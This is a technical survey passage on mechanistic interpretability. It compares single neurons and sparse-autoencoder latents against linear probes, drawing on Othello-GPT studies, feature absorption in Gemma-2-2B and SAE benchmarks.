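Using three neurons instead of one brings a large gain in every row, so we cannot tell the arrangements apart by that gain. A fourth possibility is that some of the neurons only cancel noise in the others, as the formality neuron does in the earlier example.

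A researcher can tell a union from the other two cases by counting how many neurons fire on each positive example. To tell an intersection from superposition, the researcher has to look at what each neuron does when the feature is absent. In an intersection, each neuron's other activations have a clear theme, and the neuron should score well on that theme. For example, a neuron with an F1 of 0.40 for living female soccer players could have an F1 of 1 for "is a woman". A superposed neuron's other activations have no such theme. The test can still fail if nobody thinks to label the theme, or if the neurons are in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues think that models almost certainly spread features over several layers, but they did not study this.

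Superposition in the strict sense requires a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, so even a clear superposed code for one phrase doesn't prove it. Gurnee and colleagues give a general argument that models have more features than neurons. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 5 million neurons and probably stores facts about more people than that. Their other evidence comes from the weights. In an idealised model of superposed phrase detectors, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases, and neurons in Pythia's early layers show this combination much more than those in later layers.

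Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to show that a probe can find a feature the network does not represent separately. A network could represent four colours and four shapes with 16 neurons, one for each combination. A linear probe for "red" would be perfect, because it could add up the four neurons for red shapes, but Olah argues that such a network has no "red" feature. The network could instead have eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape. Gurnee and colleagues describe the opposite error for this kind of representation. A probe for "red triangle" would succeed by adding the red and triangle signals, even if the network has no feature for the combination. In both cases, the probe is accurate but no single neuron matches the label, only because the label combines or splits the model's features.

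### A different feature that overlaps

One of the five sport neurons, the one for ice hockey players, appears to be a neuron for Canada. It scores reasonably well on hockey players' names because many players are Canadian, but it also fires on Canadian text unrelated to hockey and should miss players from other countries.

To separate the two properties, a researcher would collect text about Canadian hockey, hockey elsewhere, other Canadian topics, and topics involving neither, then compare the neuron's average activation across the four groups. If the neuron responds to Canada, its average will be high in both Canadian groups.

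For features of context, Gurnee and colleagues separate the context from the token by keeping the token the same. The word "return" is a keyword in many programming languages, and one neuron in Pythia 1B fires on it only in Go code, so it cannot be a neuron for the word itself. The French neuron also fires on French names in other text. A researcher could test it the same way, using words spelled alike in English and French, such as "table".

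The mismatch can also come from the probe. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, using true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the large probe picked up signs of an unexpected completion rather than of falsehood. If so, a neuron that disagrees with this probe could still be closer to the intended feature. Adding surprising true statements and familiar-sounding false ones to the dataset would help test this.

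### When a high score hides a mismatch

A good score can be misleading too. The neuron for research-paper titles mentioned earlier had an F1 above 0.95, although most of its activations were on other text. Gurnee and colleagues found that this other text was section titles, so the neuron probably responds to titles more generally.

How much a dataset inflates precision depends on how common the feature is in it. If a share π of the tokens has the feature, and the neuron fires on a share r of those and a share f of the others, its precision is

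precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a neuron fires on 98% of title tokens (r = 0.98) and 0.12% of other tokens (f = 0.0012). In a dataset where a quarter of the tokens belong to titles, its precision is 0.996 and its F1 is 0.99. In ordinary text where one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, the same neuron's precision is 0.45. Researchers should therefore report precision at the feature's natural frequency, or at least count what the neuron fires on in unselected text.

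Rare features are harder to detect. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 99% chance of being absent from a random million. Gurnee and colleagues examined one polysemantic neuron in the smallest Pythia model on 300 million tokens. Of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens, 16 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responds to "prime factors", which a researcher who saw only those examples would miss. Tests that used only English phrases would miss the German words.

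For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their French neuron responds to only one feature. Proving this would require defining "French" and searching billions of tokens for exceptions. They recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text where one would not expect French.

### Whether the label is at fault

Some of these mismatches depend on how people chose to define the labels. In "the letter written by her", "written" has a passive meaning but no auxiliary verb. If the labels counted such participles as passive verbs, the passive-verb neuron's precision would rise without any change to the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume that a model's features follow categories familiar to people.

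Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. From the premise that people and machines have different concepts, they argue that researchers need new words for the machine's. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activation correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept in ways they have yet to discover. The familiar word encourages them to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment.

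Hewitt and colleagues concede that a longer description in ordinary words may be enough, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas.

Switching methods may not reveal the right breadth for a feature either. Sparse autoencoders learn their units without human labels, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders may learn narrower, combined concepts instead of only adding concepts that smaller ones lack. The units then depend partly on the size the researcher chose.

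Still, a claim about a neuron needs a reference outside the neuron. If the neuron's own activations define its feature, every neuron matches its feature perfectly, even one with random weights. A revised definition is testable only if it specifies in advance which new inputs should make the neuron fire. For the passive-verb neuron, the researcher could define the feature as "passive verbs, neighbouring prepositions and participles that modify a noun", label new text by that rule, and score the neuron again. The text has to be new because the researcher wrote the definition to fit the errors in the old text.

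The revised definition should also be reasonably short, because a researcher could fit almost any neuron on a fixed dataset by adding enough exceptions. If each exception improves the score on the old text but not on new text, the longer definition describes the old text rather than the neuron's general behavior.

### Predicting a neuron from many concepts

Oikarinen and Weng offer a systematic way to revise the description. A probe predicts one concept from many neurons. Their method, which they call linear explanations, does the reverse and predicts one neuron from many concepts:

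s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, and s(x) is the predicted activation. The probabilities come either from human labels or from the image-and-text model SigLIP. The method then works in three steps:

1. It fits weights for all the concepts on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. It builds a short explanation by adding one concept at a time. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the next one would raise the correlation with the neuron by no more than 0.02 on another 10% of the images.
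3. It predicts the neuron's activations on the remaining 20% and measures their correlation with the real ones.

The weights can distinguish several of the readings above. For a broad neuron, most of the weight should be on a general concept. A polysemantic neuron should need weight on several unrelated concepts, like the ResNet-50 neuron that received a weight of 2.45 for decapod crustaceans, such as lobsters and crabs, and 1.30 for wind instruments. If the method had labels for both hockey and Canada, the hockey neuron's weight should be on Canada.

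These weights have the same weakness as a probe's. If nearly all the hockey examples are also Canadian, the method cannot reliably divide the weight between hockey and Canada. It also cannot identify a concept missing from its list, and may assign weight to the closest listed concepts instead.

In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, explanations based on SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the neurons and used about 4.7 concepts each. Explanations based on human labels reached 0.29, and the best earlier method, which gives one description per neuron, reached 0.19. Part of SigLIP's advantage came from the test, which used another SigLIP model to determine whether concepts were present. When the test used a model from the CLIP family instead, the scores were 0.30 for SigLIP and 0.25 for human labels.

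A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activation with its predicted value and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, the SigLIP explanations scored 0.07. The low score could mean that the neurons have no simple explanation, that the explanations are poor, or that the judging model is poor. Oikarinen and Weng believe the first accounts for a large part of the problem.

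Some MLP neurons in a transformer image model were exceptions, with correlations above 0.9, and for one of them the method correctly returned a single concept. Applying the method to language models would require labelling every token for many concepts, which is much more work than labelling one feature for a probe.

### Groups of neurons in a newer language model

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) takes the common view that superposition entangles neurons, so they do not usually correspond to clean concepts. Arora and colleagues are more optimistic about neurons, but their results do not require one neuron per concept either. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a large estimated influence on the answer. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into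 six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "state" and "capital".

The groups contain several of the mismatches described above. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other mainly to various places in Texas, so neither would score well as a detector of the word "Dallas". Of the six "state" neurons, one is specific to English, another works across languages, and a third has a broader meaning. A test for the single best neuron would find at most one member of each group.

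This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can share a recognisable concept in a current type of model, but weak evidence of how often that happens. Language models wrote the neuron descriptions, and Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand because those descriptions were meaningful. They did not score the groups against human labels for "Dallas" or "state", so the precision and recall of each group are unknown.

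## A test with known answers: a model that plays Othello

Labels are easier to get for a board game than for the Llama neurons, because a short program can compute the true state of the board after every move, without annotation errors. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used one such game, Othello, in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

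Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It predicts the next move from only the list of squares played so far. Its top prediction is an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any game that began with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

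### How the labels decided the finding

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, while probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the accuracies they report for the best layer:

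| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing each square's most common state at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe fails on colours because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × p = 1, so black discs occur at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates these two pairs of points. If the model represents m and p along separate directions, a linear probe can recover either one but not their product, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute.

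An accuracy of 75% is weak evidence that the model represents colour linearly. On average, about 53% of the squares are occupied during a game, so a probe that identified exactly which squares were occupied but assigned their colours at random would score 73.4%. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored almost the same, 73.3%, on the first layer of an untrained network.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a probe covers. The floor is the score reachable from simple inputs, and the ceiling is the score reachable from the full input. With a floor of 73.4% and a ceiling of 100%, the linear probe for colours covers 6% of the gap and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covers 98%. Li and colleagues' best linear probe, which scored about 80%, would cover 23%.

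The wrong labels would have misled a test of neurons in the same way. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when the disc on square F3 is yours. If it is black's turn as often as white's, that disc is black half the time, so the neuron's precision and recall for "F3 is black" are both about 0.5. The neuron would look like a poor match, although its F1 for "F3 is yours" is 1.

Even computed labels can be wrong if the program applies the wrong rule. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the list of moves doesn't record this. A program that calls black discs "mine" on every odd-numbered move would therefore swap "mine" and "yours" after a missed turn. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, avoid this by replaying each game to see whose turn it is. Their linear probe is 99.4% accurate in the layer they studied. *MetaOthello* (2026) finds that such probes also work on models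 trained on variants of the rules.

### Checking the directions by intervention

To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed its activations during a game. For example, to turn a disc from yours to mine, they added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the residual stream. They then took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They counted the legal moves missing from this list and the illegal moves on it.

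Over 1,000 test cases, the model's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board with this intervention, and 2.72 without it. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations until the nonlinear probe produces the desired output, left 0.12. The drop from 2.72 to 0.10 is strong evidence that the "mine" and "yours" directions affect the model's moves.

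In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the probe had missed a second linear representation of the board. They removed each square's probe directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as no better than random, so they found no second linear representation in that layer.

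However, the model doesn't always need the full board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board directions still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

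### Reading one neuron through the probes

A probe for one square has three weight vectors, one each for mine, yours and empty. Adding the same vector to all three doesn't change the probe's output, so only the differences between them matter. Two directions per square are therefore enough, one from occupied to empty and one from mine to yours. The cosines between a neuron's input weights and these directions show which squares affect the neuron and in which state. Researchers can also compare the neuron's output weights with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next move.

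*othello gpt 0* (2025) applies this method to a smaller model that plays on a 6×6 board. In one example, the input weights of neuron 415 in layer 5 point towards F2 being empty, F3 being yours and F4 being mine. These squares are next to each other in a column, so a new disc on F2 would trap the opposing disc on F3 between itself and the disc on F4. This makes F2 a legal move, and the neuron's output weights raise its score.

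This neuron would do badly in a test against any single probe. In this model's data, half of the squares are empty, and the occupied ones are evenly split between mine and yours. Suppose also that the three squares are independent, which is a simplification, and that the neuron fires exactly when all three conditions hold. Its scores would be:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
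| F2 is empty | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| F3 is yours | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| F4 is mine | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cosines would be more informative. If the input weights were an equal mix of three perpendicular probe directions, the cosine with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58. A researcher with only the probe for F3 would see a fairly high cosine and a very low recall, and might conclude that the neuron detects F3 poorly. The neuron is completely understandable, but it matches no single probe because it computes a combination of what three probes detect. This differs from the compound features discussed for language models, where the label, not the neuron, combines several of the model's features.

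The neuron's output weights are harder to interpret in terms of the board. The direction that raises the score for F2 overlaps with the directions for "E3 is yours" and "D4 is mine", because these states often occur when F2 is legal. Someone who compared the output weights only with the board probes would wrongly conclude that the neuron's function is to update E3 and D4.

### Neurons that follow rules

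Neurons of this kind are common in the full-size model. In a test on 60,000 board states, 610 neurons each detected, with an F1 above 0.99, a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns that can make it a legal move, so a neuron that detects only two or three of them would have low recall for a label such as "F2 is a legal move", even if it detects those patterns almost perfectly.

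Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the true state of the game. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is F3 yours?", with a prediction at the end of each path. The questions could use 320 features, five for each of the 64 squares: its three possible states, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped a disc there. They limited each path to four questions.

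The paths that lead to high activations form a readable rule, with "and" between the conditions on each path and "or" between paths. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (45%), the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. A weighted sum of the same features did worse. One would expect this if many neurons require several conditions at once, because a weighted sum rises partway when only some of them hold.

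The 45% depends on the cut-off and on the size of the trees. A move that traps four discs in a row depends on six squares, which is more than one path through a tree can check. Some of the remaining neurons may therefore follow longer rules. Others may respond to something continuous or work only as part of a group.

Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the activations' projections along the probe directions, and these did about as well as the trees trained on the true board. This is good evidence that probes can replace true labels in this model. A rough calculation suggests why. If three probes are each 99.4% accurate and their errors are independent, a neuron that perfectly matches the three-square pattern above would get an F1 of 0.97 to 0.98 against the combined probe labels. The probes are therefore good enough to test this neuron, if the researcher combines them correctly.

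Another option is to train one probe on the combination, but a linear probe may not detect it as accurately. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether the move just played was legal, which depends on many alternative patterns. It was 89% accurate when half the moves were legal, compared with 99.4% for probes of the state of individual squares.

Neurons that fire similarly can also have different functions. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose trees gave the highest F1 for "the last move flipped the disc on G2". The output weights of two of them push the residual stream towards "G2 is yours", which is correct because the flipped disc now belongs to the player who has just moved. The other two have different functions related to G2.

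### Do the rules describe what the neurons do?

Singh and colleagues tested the rules by replacing the activations of the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the values their trees predicted. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what the model needs from these neurons.

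The second, more specific test used two patterns that make a move legal for each of the 60 playable squares, for instance one along a diagonal and one along a row. The researchers set the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern to zero, then compared positions that had only the first pattern with positions that had only the second. If the rules are right, the move should lose more probability in positions with only the first pattern.

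| Effect on the move's probability | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Falls below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The difference is in the expected direction and reaches tenfold for the outer squares. But Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weaker results there, so the figures for all 60 squares are the fairer summary. Even on the outer squares, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. The neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but other parts of the model can often produce it without them, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

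### Probes compared with autoencoder latents

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compare linear probes with sparse autoencoder latents in an Othello model of the same design. They conclude that the latents disentangle what the model has learned better than the probes, which mainly find features that help classification.

Their evidence is two sets of board maps. For the autoencoders, they took up to 50 latents per training run that predicted a square's state with an AUC above 0.7, then counted how often each square appeared over ten runs. For the probes, they counted how many MLP neurons had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with each square's "mine" direction. The latent maps showed clear patterns, such as strong activity at the corners and edges in layer 1, while the probe maps were more scattered.

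The first set of maps scores latents against true labels, while the second compares neurons with probe directions, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. A scattered map in the second set shows how the neurons are distributed over the board, but it isn't evidence that the probes are entangled.

An AUC of 0.7 is also easy to reach in this game. If a square is equally likely to be filled at any point in the game, a latent whose activation simply falls as the game goes on would have an AUC of 0.83 for "this square is empty". The same latent would have that AUC for every such square.

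Du and colleagues also looked for latents that represent whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. The best latent in layer 2 had an AUC of 0.95 for a corner square. Discs in corners can never be flipped, so "stable" and "occupied" are the same label there, and the score can't be used to determine which of them the latent represents. The latents linked to stability also varied between two training runs, and Du and colleagues concede that these latents may represent simpler features, such as arrangements of edge and corner discs.

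The result of such a comparison also depends on the autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active latents. The autoencoders' F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, although a linear probe on the same layer reached 99.4% accuracy.

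## The same test on sparse autoencoder latents

Autoencoder latents also fall short of probes in language models, where researchers have studied the reasons in more detail. From an activation vector a, a sparse autoencoder computes its latents f and a reconstruction â:

f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

There are more latents than coordinates in a, but the training loss penalises active latents as well as reconstruction errors. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few decoder directions (the columns of W_dec), weighted by how strongly their latents fire. If the model stores its features in superposition, researchers hope that each latent will recover one of them.

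Sparse autoencoders are trained without human labels, so a latent needs the same test as a neuron before anyone calls it a "French" latent. In the common designs, a latent fires when w·a + b exceeds a threshold, where w is its row of W_enc. A linear probe could learn the same w, so the comparison favours the probe, as it does with single neurons. The size of the gap between probe and latent, and the inputs that produce it, are more informative than the gap's existence.

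### Twenty-six letters

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested latents on a feature whose labels are beyond dispute, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples followed by a line such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at the token "dog". They trained one probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine with the probe. Cosines between weights can mislead, as the French example showed, but here one or two latents clearly stood out for each letter. Selecting latents with a one-latent probe gave nearly identical results.

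They repeated this for the autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. None of them matched the probes' F1. At low L0 (the average number of latents active on a token), the letter latents had high precision and low recall, and at high L0 the reverse was true. On average, F1 was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

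A latent's recall can suffer when another latent fires in its place. In layer 3, latent 6510 of an autoencoder with an L0 of 59 seems to detect words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. To test whether this contribution matters, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score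 by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

They then removed the component along the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test on what was left, and the effect disappeared. At a cosine of 0.12, that component accounts for only 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length (0.12² ≈ 0.014), yet the model's answer depended on it. This is strong evidence that latent 1085 supplies the first letter of "short", though it comes from a detailed study of one word.

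### Why the general latent stops firing

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A latent seems to track a general feature but fails to activate on some inputs that have it, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead. They trace the problem to the penalty on active latents. Because "short" starts with S, an autoencoder that activates one latent for the word and another for words starting with S is penalized for both. It can avoid the second penalty by adding the S direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and switching the S latent off for that word.

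Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features on perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two feature directions.

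A short proof explains why training favours this solution. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, both of length 1, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | p − δc | p |
| Child's latent | c | c + δp |

When both features are present, the activation vector is p + c. The parent's latent then fires at (p − δc)·(p + c) = 1 − δ and the child's latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

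(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so full absorption halves the penalty on these inputs. Many autoencoders fix the decoder directions at length 1. Under full absorption, the child's latent then has to fire at √2, which makes the total about 1.41, still less than 2.

In the toy model, the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. Under full absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 20% of inputs where the parent occurs alone, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. A linear probe for the parent can read the direction p and reach an F1 of 1. The parent's and child's latents together still identify every occurrence of the parent, so the autoencoder has lost nothing, but the parent's latent alone scores lower than the probe.

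Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength, the parent's latent still fired alongside the child's, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. It switched off once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. The recall of such a latent depends heavily on the threshold for counting it as firing.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different merger, in which one shared direction replaces the latents of several children, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose k children are active together, and the shared direction misses a part of each with squared size α². Merging removes k − 1 active latents and adds kα² to the reconstruction error. If the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, merging lowers the total loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1), the boundary Zhang and colleagues derive. A test for "apple" would then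 find a fruit latent with high recall and low precision, the opposite of latent 6510's problem.

### Whether the probe is right

Two facts support the probe's result over the latent's for "short". The label comes from the word's spelling, so it doesn't depend on the probe or the latent. The intervention also shows that the model's answer depends on the direction the probe found. For a vaguer feature, such as "is a harmful request", people disagree about borderline cases, and a latent that does not fire on one of them may have a narrower boundary. The model may also have no output that depends on the feature clearly enough for an intervention to show whether the probe or the latent is right.

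Later papers often assume that the probe is a correct reference. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the letter probes as a way to establish "ground-truth feature directions". In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict when a latent fires and treat its weights as the true direction of that latent's concept. But a probe's weights are a filter, and some of them may only cancel noise. In *Tree SAE*, the labels also come from the latent itself, so the probe cannot show that the latent misses part of a human concept.

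Superposition can also make a probe fail. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a label may be a linear function of the underlying features but not of the activations. For example, a layer might represent three features along directions 120° apart in a plane. If all three are present at equal strength, they add up to zero, the same activation as when none is present. A probe for the first feature must get one of these cases wrong. If the three never occur together in the labelled data, held-out accuracy cannot reveal this error.

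### From an experiment to a benchmark

To measure absorption across many autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from harmless splitting, such as one autoencoder's separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". For each letter, they added latents to a k-sparse probe as long as each new one raised F1 by more than 0.03, and treated the resulting set as the letter's main latents. They then looked at words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents activated.

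Such a word counts as absorbed if one latent has the largest effect when set to zero, leads the next by at least 1.0, and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

absorbed words / words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter

The absorption rate rose as autoencoders became wider and sparser. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly absorb a feature. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the original word have little effect.

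Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made absorption one of eight standard scores for autoencoders and extended it to all layers, partial absorption and groups of absorbing latents. The extended score replaces the intervention with a calculation. If latent i fires at f_i and has decoder direction d_i, its share of the activation's extent along the probe direction v is

f_i(d_i·v) / (a·v)

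*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses a similar rule, which requires a share of at least 40%, and again finds more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders.

This calculation is faster and works in every layer, but it no longer checks whether the model uses the probe direction. The cosine threshold of 0.025 is a weak safeguard, since about one random direction in nine would pass in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream. The required 40% share is much stricter, but it also assumes that the probe direction is correct. The earlier interventions make that assumption reasonable for first letters. It is less secure in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the benchmark to families of concepts, although that study raises the cosine threshold to 0.1 and drops letters for which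 the probe's F1 is 0.6 or less.

SAEBench also includes k-sparse probing, mainly with k = 1, where the score measures how well the best single latent classifies each labelled concept. These scores can change which autoencoder looks best. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders, including some with the Matryoshka design, which requires nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. This design was slightly worse at reconstruction but had the best results for both absorption and sparse probing.

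The best single latent for a task can become more accurate without latents in general becoming easier to interpret. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) changed the encoder so that a latent's activation depends less on the length of the activation vector. On eight tasks in Qwen3-8B, the mean accuracy of the best single latent rose from 0.667 to 0.813, with no change in reconstruction quality. But a language model judged 19.2% of a sample of the new latents interpretable, compared with 20.1% of the standard ones. The accuracy measures only the best of the autoencoder's 65,536 latents for each task.

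Small differences in benchmark scores may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Between two single runs, the smallest reliable difference in one-latent accuracy was 0.035 with the original five datasets and 0.004 with a newer version that has 113. Chanin also compared four similar variants of one design, each trained from three seeds, and a different variant had the highest original score for each seed. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

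High one-latent scores also depend on the labels. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a one-latent probe to test whether a latent has a single meaning. The study acknowledges that its data has only one speaker for each of the Welsh and New Zealand accents. A latent for one of these speakers' voices would therefore pass as a latent for that speaker's accent.

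### Latents against ordinary probes

The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents help people build better classifiers. The tasks range from recognising basketball players to identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the latents whose mean activations differed most between classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic-regression probe on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

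To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task and only then looked at the test data, as a practitioner would. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than when they chose from only the ordinary methods. Adding latent-based probes also brought no meaningful average gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. With noisy labels, a latent-based probe did worse on average than plain logistic regression.

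These probes read only the last token of each text. An earlier study had reported an advantage for latents after taking each latent's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which latents did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

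Given these results, a researcher who has labels and wants a detector has good reason to train an ordinary probe. The results are weaker evidence about whether single latents match named features, because most of the comparisons used many latents at once. Two of the paper's examples provide more direct evidence on that question.

The first is a latent for the phrase "living room", which had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. The latent is narrower than the label "mentions a living room", and English test data could not have revealed this.

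In the second case, the latent may have been closer to the truth than the probe. CoLA is a dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Three language models judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On that 25%, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The vote is also an imperfect reference. Still, mistakes in the labels affect what a probe learns but not the direction of a latent.

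### When a probe succeeds and no latent qualifies

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* studies PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light signals in the Antarctic ice. Its final layer summarises each event in 256 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these using 1,024 latents, about 16 of which are active at a time. A linear probe on the 256 numbers predicted the size of the model's directional error with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent passed the study's tests for this property.

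*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* applied a stricter test to the latents than to the probe. To qualify, a latent had to keep its score after events were matched on five other variables, such as total charge and number of light pulses. The probe's 0.925 is its score on held-out events without this matching, which may account for some of the gap.

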